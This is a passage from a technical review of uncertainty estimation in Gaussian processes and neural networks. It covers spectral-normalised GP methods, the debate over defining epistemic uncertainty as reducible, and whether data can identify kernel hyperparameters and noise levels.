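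The paper's own method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), keeps the constraint on the network but uses inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that summarise the data. This approximation preserves the GP's high variance away from the data at both sizes.

Their main experiment trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether they were more uncertain about house numbers. An earlier form of deep kernel learning had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint, which is no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. But the version with the constraint also used a residual network instead of a plain one. An ordinary residual network with neither a GP nor the constraint scored 0.932, so much of the improvement may have come from the architecture. SNGP scored 0.940, DUE 0.958, and an ensemble of five separately trained networks 0.967.

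DUE also did well on a regression task with shifted inputs, predicting the effect of a treatment on infants from about 750 records. Its error was 1.63 when a random half of the cases went to an expert and 1.05 when the most uncertain half did. The same change reduced the ensemble's error from 1.74 to 1.19.

The argument above does not guarantee that the distance condition holds in practice. It needs α below 1, but van Amersfoort and colleagues set this stretching factor to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also acknowledge that the layers that shrink an image's resolution break the condition.

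### Probing a trained network

Gaussian process probes avoid training the features and the kernel together. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) keeps a trained network's weights fixed and fits a GP classifier to its activations, the numbers its units output for each input. A handful of labelled examples is enough to test whether the network represents a concept such as "warm colour".

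The probe gives separate measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. Episteme rises as epistemic uncertainty falls, and alea rises with aleatoric uncertainty. The test cases are whether an olive is a fruit, on which people disagree, and whether it is a "blicket", an invented word illustrated only by an olive in a martini glass. With activations from an image model, the probe gave olives a 57% chance of being fruit, close to the 60% of people who say they are, and its episteme was far higher for fruit than for blickets.

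To test the measures, Wang and colleagues flipped a known share of positive labels at random. The probe's probabilities followed the true shares much more closely than those of 100 linear classifiers trained on resampled data. With half of the labels flipped, the linear classifiers gave probabilities near 0 or 1 after eight or more examples. The probe also matched the best of the other methods at detecting unfamiliar images, but this is modest evidence because those images were random noise.

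A probe can only use information that the network's activations retain. Wang and colleagues trained one network only to name the colours in pictures of simple objects, and probes of every kind did poorly on shape and size. A network trained only on shape and size still represented colour well, because telling the object from the background required colour. The GP's uncertainty also depends on the choice of kernel. This kernel is based on the angle between activation vectors, each with a constant 1 added, so it may rate an activation as similar to a familiar one that points in the same direction but is a tenth of the size.

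### Recent tests

Feature collapse is still a concern. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes deep-kernel GPs as notorious for it and counters it by building scientific theory into the kernel. With 1,400 data points, the epistemic variance of a squared-exponential model collapsed near the data, while the theory-informed kernel kept a reasonable margin of uncertainty. Five years after DUE, *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses residual networks with spectral normalisation to counter feature collapse.

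*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods and says it matches ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The review also notes that SNGP trains only one set of features, so its variance leaves out uncertainty about the kernel itself. Another training run could produce features that fit the data equally well but give different distances and a different v. An ensemble captures some of this uncertainty, though ensembles have their own failures.

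Results from applications are mixed but mostly favourable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), SNGP made models trained on white blood cells or brain plaques more uncertain about images from other data sets. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) predicts which starting positions keep a particle stable in an accelerator. In one configuration, an SNGP variant was uncertain mainly at the boundary between stable and unstable positions, as it should be, while a competing method was unexpectedly uncertain well inside the stable region. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that, on the large ImageNet collection of photographs, ensembles and several other methods were clearly better than an ordinary network at detecting very different images.

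Most of these tests check only whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar inputs, which the periodic example showed is a separate question from whether the uncertainty is correct. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, measure correctness directly. They keep the inputs of 13 real data sets but generate the outputs from known priors, so they can compute the right epistemic uncertainty and compare it with the estimates of 17 methods. SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest. This is the best evidence so far that a GP on constrained features can give roughly the right values, at least for tabular data with synthetic outputs.

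Their definition of the right value also expresses the sceptical argument as a formula. For squared error, the epistemic uncertainty of a prediction is the posterior variance under the true prior, plus the squared difference between the prediction and the posterior mean under that prior. A model's own v(x) equals this sum only if its prior is right.

Suppose the function comes from a prior with ℓ = 1, but the modeller assumes ℓ = 10. After a measurement of 1 at input 0, with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the model predicts 0.87 at input 3 with a variance of 0.17. Under the true prior, the mean there is 0.01 and the variance is 1.00. The expected squared error is the true variance plus the squared difference between the two means, which comes to 1.74, about ten times the model's variance. Wizgall and colleagues found that most of the 17 methods followed the posterior variance more closely than this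 sum, and so did not capture the error in the prediction itself.

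## The case against defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible

The definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove does not specify which data. In the one-observation model, with s² = 1, σ² = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, repeating the measurement at 0 endlessly leaves v(2) at 0.98, while a single measurement at 2 lowers it to 0.09. Both count as "more data", so whether this uncertainty is reducible depends on which data someone can collect.

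Critics of the definition think the two-way split merges things that need separate names. Some want to add a third category, and others want to replace the two terms with more precise quantities.

### A coin that the training data cannot reveal

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) formalizes this difficulty in a proof. Its example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and every outcome is either 0 or 1. One fair coin toss at the start sets a hidden value J to 0 or 1. At input 0, the outcomes are fair coin tosses independent of J. At input 1, the outcome always equals J. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the outcome at input 1.

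Training outcomes at input 0 contain no information about J, so the uncertainty at input 1 stays at that of a fair coin, which is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information between J and the outcome is the full 0.693 nats. The variance is also entirely epistemic, at 0.25. One measurement at input 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty there.

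In this example, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual definition. The measure is the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown quantity, which makes all the uncertainty here epistemic. But epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as whatever disappears as training data accumulate, and by that definition none of it is epistemic. With only two categories, it would then have to be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

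The conflict remains when the outcome is somewhat noisy. Suppose the outcome at input 1 equals J only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.368 nats and the aleatoric part is 0.325, and data from input 0 still don't change either part. One measurement at input 1 lowers the epistemic part to 0.146, and ten measurements lower it to 0.006 or less.

The contradiction is exact only if the training data never include input 1. If one training input in a thousand is a 1, enough data will reveal J, and the definition holds again. But that can take many measurements. By Young's lower bound, the epistemic part in the noisy version would still be at least 0.092 after 780 measurements.

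### Three parts instead of two

Young's remedy is to say which ways of collecting data are available and to divide uncertainty into three parts:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the hidden quantity;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

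Variances in the one-observation model can be divided in the same way. Here the hidden quantity is the function, and the existing source is repeated observations at 0.

| Distance from 0 | Aleatoric | Reducible by repeats at 0 | Reducible only by measuring elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0334 | 0.6321 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0017 | 0.9817 |

The two epistemic columns add up to v. The first is exactly 1.1 times the noise term that Faulwasser and Molodchyk separated out, because repeated measurements at 0 also remove the small error caused by shrinking the observation.

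When the existing source supplies inputs from a whole interval, the boundary between the two epistemic parts depends on the kernel. Suppose all measurements lie between −3 and 3, and the kernel is Matérn with ν = 1/2, s² = 1 and ℓ = 1. Beyond 3, the function depends on its values in the interval only through its value at 3, so even unlimited data from the interval leave v(4) at 1 − exp(−2), or 0.86. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the same data would reduce v(4) to zero, because the function's values on any interval determine it everywhere.

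That second result has little practical value. With a squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, v(2) is 0.98 if we know the function's exact value at 0, 0.91 if we also know its first derivative there, 0.76 if we know the first two, and 0.37 if we know the first four. Estimating the higher derivatives from noisy measurements close to 0 is extremely slow. Within 0.1 of zero, the part of the fourth derivative that the lower derivatives don't predict typically changes the function by no more than 0.00002, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Detecting this effect takes more than 200 million measurements.

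Even under a Matérn kernel with ν = 7/2, some of v(2) would remain after any amount of nearby data. Rasmussen and Williams considered this kernel hard to tell from smoother ones, so a modeller who calls v(2) reducible by nearby data is relying on a smoothness assumption that the data can barely test.

### An epistemic term that grows with data

Young also gives a Gaussian process example in which the epistemic term rises as data accumulate. The model has two candidate kernels, each with probability one half. Both have a length scale of 1, and they are identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training data lie. Outside that range, functions from the second kernel are larger, by a factor that reaches 1.25 at an input of 4. The noise variance is 0.04. Young's epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome at 4 and the identity of the correct kernel. Averaged over 20,000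 simulated training sets, it rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 measurements to 0.01446 with 32, increasing at every step in between.

A general identity explains the rise. The reduction in the epistemic term from one more measurement Z equals the information Z gives about the kernel, minus the information Z would give about the kernel if we already knew the outcome at 4. Here the first quantity is zero, because the two kernels give identical predictions for every measurement between −3 and 3. The second is positive, because if we knew the outcome at 4 was large, a measurement at 2.9 would help to show whether the function itself was large there or the second kernel had enlarged it. The reduction is therefore negative, so the term grows.

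Before any data, both kernels predict a mean of 0 at 4, with function variances of 1 and 1.56, so their predictions differ only in width. Suppose the data then move the first kernel's prediction to a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.65. The second kernel's mean is always 1.25 times as large and its variance 1.56 times as large, so it now predicts 0.75 with a variance of 1.02. Because the means now differ too, a measurement at 4 would reveal slightly more about which kernel is correct than it would have before.

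This surprising result depends on what Young counts as unknown. The only hidden variable in the experiment is which kernel holds, so uncertainty about the function under each kernel, v(x), falls into the term that Young calls aleatoric. As data accumulate in this experiment, the "aleatoric" term shrinks and the "epistemic" term grows. Before any data, an outcome at 4 would give about 1.75 nats of information about the kernel and the function together, and only about 0.01 nats of that concerns the kernel.

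If the hidden variable also includes the function, the rise disappears. Measurements are then independent once we know the hidden variable, so another measurement can never increase the expected mutual information. Young's coin example meets this independence condition, because once we know J, there is nothing more to learn about input 1. The objection therefore weakens the claim that data can increase epistemic uncertainty, but it does not affect the proof about the coin.

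Young's choice of hidden variable gives its oddest result when the two candidate kernels differ only in length scale. Far from all data, both kernels give the same prior prediction, so learning which one is correct would not change it. Young therefore reports zero epistemic uncertainty there, even though v is at its maximum of s². At moderate distances, the epistemic uncertainty rises until there are about 12 measurements, then falls as the data begin to identify the length scale.

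The result also gives a statistical test of whether the training data can distinguish the candidate kernels. If they cannot, the epistemic term cannot fall as data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that they can. In simulations, Young's test never rejected the hypothesis that the data cannot distinguish the kernels in ten runs with the two kernels above, and it rejected that hypothesis in all ten runs with kernels whose signal variances were 1 and 4 everywhere. A term that appears flat is inconclusive, since it might be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs a known list of candidate kernels, which real applications rarely provide.

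### Ensembles that stop disagreeing

Many people estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several neural networks from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young tested this on the noisy coin problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.3681 nats. Groups of eight small networks received a string of irrelevant bits from input 0 and learned to predict the outcome at input 1, with a fresh value of J for every training example. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true epistemic uncertainty had not changed.

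The networks agreed because they had learned the task well. The best single prediction for someone who does not know J is 50%, and each network converged to it. To represent the uncertainty correctly, about half of the networks would have to predict 10% and the others 90%, but the training objective penalises both answers. No calibration check would reveal the problem, because a prediction of 50% is right on average over many such cases.

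Unlike these networks, which learned from many related problems, an ensemble usually trains on one data set. Young analyses this case for linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Suppose each model starts from random weights with standard deviation α and is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The variance of the ensemble's predictions at an input x is then α²‖r‖², where r is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖r‖². With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's variance would be 100 times too small. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 models, the ensemble's variance matched α²‖r‖² with a median error of 1.9%.

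Young concludes that disagreement follows the training procedure and not the epistemic term. For the linear models, this can be put more mildly, because the formula α²‖r‖² is also the posterior variance of a noise-free GP with a linear kernel and a signal variance of α². The starting scale therefore acts as a prior, and the ensemble is exactly right if that scale matches the function. The danger is that people usually choose starting weights to make training work, without treating them as an assumption about the function.

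### Labels that depend on the model

Young does not claim to be the first to separate an uncertainty's source from its reducibility. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition already made the label "epistemic" or "aleatoric" depend on the modeller. They thought the labels useful because they show which uncertainties more effort could reduce, and because epistemic uncertainties can make events depend on each other in ways engineers may overlook.

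Recording an extra variable can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, even though the physical system stays the same. Suppose we have measured a function at 0 so often that v(0) is practically zero and only the noise variance of 0.1 remains. Suppose also that 0.08 of this variance comes from unrecorded changes in room temperature. Once we add temperature as an input, the noise variance falls to 0.02, but the other 0.08 becomes epistemic variance because we don't yet know how temperature affects the outcome. The total is still 0.1 at first, and only later measurements with recorded temperatures will reduce it.

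Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about classifiers. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate completely when a second is added, although the richer model needs more data to fit. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds together, therefore avoids saying that "more data" reduces epistemic uncertainty. Extra rows in a table of data can reduce the epistemic part, while extra columns tend to increase it but can reduce the aleatoric part.

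The two kinds of uncertainty also overlap when we estimate the noise. Li and colleagues give the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers use historical records to estimate how much it varies, so limited data makes their model of the randomness uncertain. In a GP, the corresponding quantity is the noise variance σ², which the formula for v(x) treats as known.

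A poor model creates a different classification problem. If someone fits a straight line to noise-free values of x² between −1 and 1, the residuals have a variance of about 0.089 however many values there are. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, find that researchers disagree about what to call this variance. It is aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty means whatever the best model in the chosen class cannot predict, but not if it means variation in the outcome at a fixed input, because a curve would remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty also leave this variance out.

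Kirchhof and colleagues think the labels become even less stable for a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. A vague request leaves the answer uncertain, but one more question might resolve that uncertainty. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view, the uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot plans to ask, becomes aleatoric when it stops asking, and becomes epistemic again if it comes up with another question.

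### One word for several quantities

Researchers also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty even when the model and the data are fixed. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought and illustrate the conflict with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the data have ruled out every value for the probability of "yes" except 0 and 1. On one view, epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be, because the two remaining values give opposite predictions. On another, it is close to zero, because only two values remain. A third school measures it by distance from the training data, which the example does not specify.

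Mutual information fits the first view. It is 0.693 nats for the two extreme hypotheses, but only 0.193 if every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A measure that counted the remaining hypotheses would rank the second case higher. The posterior variance v(x) of a GP also fits the first view, because it measures how much the plausible functions differ at x.

Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty may also fail to separate in practice. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes how Mucsányi and colleagues compared twelve methods. For every method, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. This evidence doesn't apply to GP regression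 with constant noise, because the aleatoric part is the same at every input and so cannot vary with v(x).

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, blame the confusion on using two words for too many quantities. They start from a decision and a loss function, and define uncertainty as the loss a person expects from the decision they think is best. For a numerical prediction with squared error, this is the variance. The reducible part is how much unlimited new data would lower that expected loss on average. Computing it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data.

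In the one-observation model, the reducible part of the uncertainty in predicting f(2) with squared error is 0.0017 if the policy is to repeat the measurement at 0, and the full 0.983 if the policy is to measure at 2. These numbers match Young's three-way division, although Bickford Smith and colleagues reach them without a third category. They add that the policy doesn't matter in one special case, when the model is correct, the updating follows Bayes' rule exactly and the new inputs densely cover the whole input space.

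They also object to reading mutual information as the reducible part, because it is only the model's forecast of how much uncertainty more data will remove. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, the next toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and the mutual information, which is the expected reduction from endless tosses, is 0.193 nats. The actual reduction is the full 0.693 nats if the coin always lands heads and zero if it is fair. The forecast is correct on average over all such coins but can be far off for a particular one.

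A GP with fixed hyperparameters has no such forecasting error in its variance, because v(x) does not depend on the measured values. The model can calculate exactly how much planned measurements will lower v(x), but its actual error may not fall by the same amount. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore argue that a model's uncertainty does not measure its accuracy, and that only outside data can show whether to trust the model.

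One proposal is to replace the two terms altogether. Kirchhof and colleagues would instead keep them as a rough guide to what a method is for, provided authors also say exactly what they mean by them and what they want the estimate to do. The second proposal seems easier to adopt, since by 2024 about one new preprint a day was using the terms.

### "Reducible in principle"

The natural defence is that nobody meant the definition so literally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman wrote that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle", and they asked what "reducible" means before adopting the word. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) says the reduction is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data sufficiently cover the input space and the learning method is flexible enough. Young's coin example does not meet the coverage condition, because no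 training data come from input 1.

Young replies that this defence concedes the point. If some data would reduce the uncertainty and other data would not, reducibility depends on the source of data as well as the uncertainty, and the definition has to name the source. The definition could instead allow every possible source, but then it would be too broad. Footage from a high-speed camera could in principle let someone predict how a coin will land, so even the uncertainty about a coin toss, the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, would become epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman exclude this by setting aside Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle, but a camera is a much more ordinary source of information.

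Young's other reply is that some of the methods researchers use assume more data of the same kind will help, whatever the researchers would say if asked. They respond to uncertain cases by sampling more from the same source, and they check an estimator by confirming that its output shrinks as the data set grows. At least one popular estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula. Although *JUCAL* is carefully worded, it reports such a check among its results. On the coin problem, this check would reject a correct estimator and accept one that wrongly shrank to zero.

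This criticism is fair when new data come from the same regions of the input space as the old data. It is weaker against the many methods that can choose to measure at the uncertain input.

Epistemic uncertainty can be defined as shared error, without mentioning reducibility. In the noisy coin example, two measurements at input 1 agree 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent, because both depend on J. Their correlation is 0.64, which is the epistemic share of the variance, and it is the same wherever the training data come from. Which data would reduce the uncertainty is a separate question. For a GP with fixed hyperparameters, the reduction can be computed for each data-collection plan in advance. In the one-observation model, for example, a second measurement at 1 would lower v(2) from 0.98 to 0.61.

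## Can data determine the length scale and the noise level?

All of these calculations treat the length scale, signal variance and noise variance as known, but users nearly always have to estimate them. If data can determine all three, v(x) is an estimate that more data will improve. If not, the sceptics are at least partly right, because some of the reported uncertainty comes from a prior or from the software's starting values. *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a tutorial that uses the statistics package Stan, calls estimating these parameters "a notoriously challenging problem".

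### Fit and complexity

The standard method looks for the hyperparameters that maximise the log marginal likelihood,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The term containing y measures fit, and becomes strongly negative when the observations form a pattern that is unlikely under the kernel. The log-determinant term penalises complexity. A short length scale allows a wide range of data sets, so each gets a low probability, and the determinant measures how wide that range is. The last term is a constant.

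For two measurements one unit apart, with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the complexity term rises from −0.10 for a very short length scale to 0.78 for a very long one. This same gain drives feature collapse. When both measurements are 1, the fit term also favours the long length scale, rising from −0.91 to −0.48. When they are 1 and −1, the fit term instead falls from −0.91 to −10, because a very long length scale can explain the difference only as noise. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, illustrates the choice on a larger data set with fitted curves for three length scales: one too short, one too long and one about right.

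### Two explanations of the same wiggles

The marginal likelihood can have more than one peak. Rasmussen and Williams give an example in their textbook with seven measurements and s² fixed at 1. At one peak, the length scale is short and the noise small, so the curve bends to follow the points. At the other, the length scale is long and the noise large, so the curve is much flatter and most of the scatter counts as noise. The low-noise peak is about 60% higher, too small a margin to reject the other peak. Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, describes such peaks as different interpretations of the data.

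Software usually reports only one of the two peaks. w3cschool's *Gaussian process regression with noise-level estimation* has a similar pair, and the low-noise peak is again higher. But the fitting routine climbs from its starting value, so an unlucky start can lead it to the lower, high-noise peak.

With only two measurements, the ambiguity is exact. The likelihood then depends on the hyperparameters only through the variance of each measurement, s² + σ², and the covariance between them. Suppose the measurements are at 0 and 1, and compare two models:

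- low noise: s² = 1, σ² = 0.1, ℓ = 0.85
- high noise: s² = 0.55, σ² = 0.55, ℓ = 2.29

Both settings give each measurement a variance of 1.1 and the pair a covariance of 0.5, so they have the same likelihood whatever values we measure. But they divide the predictive variance very differently between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

| Input | Low noise: v + σ² | Epistemic share | High noise: v + σ² | Epistemic share |
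|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 | 47% | 0.20 + 0.55 = 0.75 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.74 + 0.10 = 0.84 | 88% | 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85 | 35% |
| 10 | 1.00 + 0.10 = 1.10 | 91% | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 | 50% |

At an input of 2, the two models give almost the same total uncertainty for a prediction. Enough repeated measurements there would remove most of that uncertainty under the low-noise model but leave most of it under the high-noise model.

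Measurements at other distances help distinguish the models. The function's values at 0 and 2 have a covariance of 0.06 in the low-noise model and 0.38 in the high-noise one. This works only if some measurements lie within about a length scale of each other. If they are all many length scales apart, K is s² times the identity and the likelihood depends only on the sum s² + σ², so the function's variation can't be distinguished from noise, however many measurements there are.

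### Why repeated measurements help

Two measurements at the same input share the same function value, so their difference is pure noise with variance 2σ², which is 0.2 in the low-noise model and 1.1 in the high-noise one. A single pair barely distinguishes the two models, but if the low-noise model is true, ten pairs typically favour it by about 80 to 1. The pairs can be at ten different inputs, and the comparison doesn't depend on the kernel or the length scale. With N pairs, the estimate of σ² has a relative standard error of √(2/N), or 20% for 50 pairs.

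Repeated measurements would also have helped explain the nugget effect in the mining data. Measuring the vein again at the same spot reveals the measurement error, and the rest of the jump must then be real variation within 5 feet. Repeats cannot reveal a constant sensor error, because they all share it.

### What denser data can determine

Without repeated measurements, the natural alternative is to measure more densely. Statisticians have studied what happens to the estimates as the number of measurements in a fixed region goes to infinity.

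Zhang (2004) proved in *Inconsistent Estimation and Asymptotically Equal Interpolations in Model-Based Geostatistics* that for Matérn kernels with up to three inputs, no method can recover both s² and ℓ from such data. Only the combination s²/ℓ^(2ν) can be recovered, and his proof of that assumes the smoothness ν is known.

The case ν = 1/2 shows why. Over a short distance d, the function changes by an amount with variance of about 2s²d/ℓ, which depends on s² and ℓ only through their ratio s²/ℓ. Dense data contain many short steps, so they determine this ratio precisely. The signal variance s² can be estimated separately only from the function's slow rises and falls, and a fixed region contains only a few of them.

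Zhang simulated a function on the unit square, using s² = 1 and ℓ = 0.2. Increasing the number of measurements from 125 to 289 reduced the standard deviation of the estimated ratio by 42%, but that of the estimated s² by only 4%. Even with 289 measurements, 10% of the estimates of s² were below 0.65 or above 1.48.

This hardly matters inside the region. Zhang predicted the function at 31 unmeasured points, first with the true s² and ℓ and then with s² = 2 and ℓ = 0.4, which have the same ratio s²/ℓ. The predictions and their variances were nearly identical. With s² = 1.8 and ℓ = 0.4, the variances were visibly different, although that kernel looks closer to the true one on a graph.

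The choice of values matters a great deal outside the measured region. For one input and no noise, the variance at a distance d past the last measurement is s²(1 − exp(−2d/ℓ)). The table compares the two pairs of values that Zhang found almost interchangeable.

| Distance past the data | s² = 1, ℓ = 0.2 | s² = 2, ℓ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

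In *Gaussian Process Regression*, Gramacy finds GP extrapolation somewhat reassuring because the variance at least returns predictably to its prior value. Zhang's theorem implies that data from a fixed region may never be enough to determine what that value should be. This strongly supports the sceptical view of v far from the data and the Bayesian view close to them.

The theorem does not cover a region that keeps growing. Both parameters then become recoverable, because the region contains more and more of the slow variation. The sine-curve example was close to this case, with a range about 17 length scales wide and three measurements per length scale, but its signal variance was fixed at 1 and not estimated.

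The theorem also doesn't apply to the squared-exponential kernel, since exact values on any interval determine the whole function, and therefore both s² and ℓ. But determining them this way again relies on tiny high-order derivatives that realistic data can barely reveal. If a modeller gets a precise estimate of s² from a narrow region, much of that precision probably comes from the smoothness assumption.

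In *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models*, Tang, Zhang and Banerjee (2019) added noise to the problem and proved that ever denser data determine the noise variance, even if the assumed s² and ℓ are wrong. As measurements get closer together, the function values at neighbouring points become nearly equal, so the neighbours act almost like repeated measurements of the same point. As before, s² and ℓ can't be recovered separately with three or fewer input variables. They can be with five or more, and the proof leaves the case of four open.

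The combination s²/ℓ^(2ν) can still be recovered from noisy data, but slowly. The error in the estimated noise variance shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With D input variables, the error in the combination shrinks as n^(−1/(2 + 4ν/D)). For one input variable, halving it takes 16 times as much data when ν = 1/2 and 4,096 times as much when ν = 5/2. These rates depend on an assumption about the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix that Tang, Zhang and Banerjee support with numerical evidence but do not prove in general. They also hold the length scale fixed during the fit in their proofs, although their simulation results looked the same when they estimated it too.

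Those simulations used ν = 1/2 on a unit square, with s² = 1 and σ² = 0.2. With a length scale of 0.13, increasing the number of measurements from 400 to 1,600 reduced the standard deviation of the noise estimate from 0.053 to 0.017, but that of the signal variance estimate only from 0.22 to 0.20. With a length scale of 0.05, about the average spacing of 400 points, at least one noise estimate in twenty was practically zero. So data that are dense enough in theory can still be too sparse to separate noise from a rapidly changing function.

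A wrong noise variance also makes predictions inside the region persistently less accurate. In the simulations, predictions approached the best possible accuracy only when both the noise variance and the combination were right.

### Certainty from constant data

The estimates can fail much worse when measurements have no noise, as with computer simulations. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, proved that if all the measurements differ from the prior mean by the same amount, even if there are only two, the estimated length scale is infinite, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere.

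The reason lies in the marginal likelihood. Suppose two noise-free measurements one unit apart both equal 1, with s² = 1 and a prior mean of zero. As ℓ grows, the fit term approaches −½ and the determinant of the covariance matrix shrinks to zero. The complexity term therefore rises without limit, so no finite ℓ maximizes the marginal likelihood.

When the data are nearly constant, the estimated length scale is finite but unstable. With a squared-exponential kernel, measurements of 1 and 1.1 give a length scale of about 10, while measurements of 1 and 1.01 give about 100. Ten units from the midpoint between the two inputs, the posterior standard deviation is 0.51 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, so changing one measurement by 0.09 shrinks it by a factor of about 70. Karvonen and Oates call the estimation problem ill-posed because tiny changes in the data can change the predictive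 distribution this sharply.

Their main theorem covers Matérn kernels, and they extend the result for constant data to the squared-exponential kernel with one input. They also show that several obvious repairs fail. Estimating s² at the same time still gives an infinite length scale, as does fitting a mean function that leaves a constant error. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each measurement from the others, also fails. Williams points out that its squared-error version also cannot determine the overall scale of the kernel, because it ignores the predictive variances.

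Constant data can arise in practice. An optimiser may start in a flat part of its search space, or two simulators of the same process may differ by a constant. For data on a grid, Karvonen and Oates prove a similar result for each input separately. If the measurements do not change along one input, its estimated length scale is infinite. They see this as some justification for automatic relevance determination, but the estimate would also be infinite if the input mattered only outside the range of the grid.

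Adding a noise variance keeps v above zero, but only slightly. As the length scale goes to infinity with s² = 1, v approaches σ²/(n + σ²) at every input. With σ² = 0.1 and ten measurements, that is 0.0099, the same as after ten measurements at a single input, because all inputs are equivalent when the length scale is infinite. If the assumed noise is large enough, even data that vary can produce an infinite length scale. Karvonen and Oates found this numerically for several sets of three measurements but did not prove it. It happens because, with enough noise, any data could have come from a constant function.

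### When the noise varies with the input

Many real processes are noisier in some places than in others. A model with heteroscedastic noise replaces σ² by a function r(x), the noise variance at x. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1998) gave the logarithm of r its own Gaussian process, which keeps the variance positive. If R is the diagonal matrix of noise variances at the training inputs, the posterior variance becomes

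v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + R)⁻¹kₓ,

and the predictive variance is v(x) + r(x).

Because we don't observe r directly, the posterior no longer has a closed formula. Goldberg and colleagues drew samples from it, which is slow. Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007) proposed a faster method. It fits an ordinary GP, estimates the noise at each training input from the residuals, and fits a second GP to the logarithms of those estimates. It then refits the function with the new noise levels and repeats these steps until the results converge.

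This flexibility makes it harder to tell the function from the noise. Suppose the measurements are almost flat in one part of the range and jump about in another. If the noise is constant, it must be small because the first part is almost flat, so the jumps must come from the function. Under a heteroscedastic model, the jumps could instead be noise confined to the second part.

The data also contain very little information about the noise at any one input. Even when the function is known perfectly, a single residual estimates the log noise variance with a standard deviation of 2.2, which is a factor of nine in the variance. The model must therefore pool residuals from neighbouring inputs. How far it pools them depends on the length scale of the noise process, which is one more hyperparameter to estimate. Ten repeats at the same input would reduce the factor from nine to about 1.6 without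 pooling across inputs.

Away from the data, r(x) is extrapolated just as the mean is. The log noise variance returns to its prior mean over its own length scale. If this prior mean is log 0.1 and the prior variance is 1, the noise variance far from the data has a 95% range from 0.014 to 0.71 and an average of 0.165. Kersting and colleagues' method uses only the most likely log variance, so it would give 0.1. A robot that learns from demonstrations how much a movement may vary has the same problem wherever nobody has demonstrated the movement.

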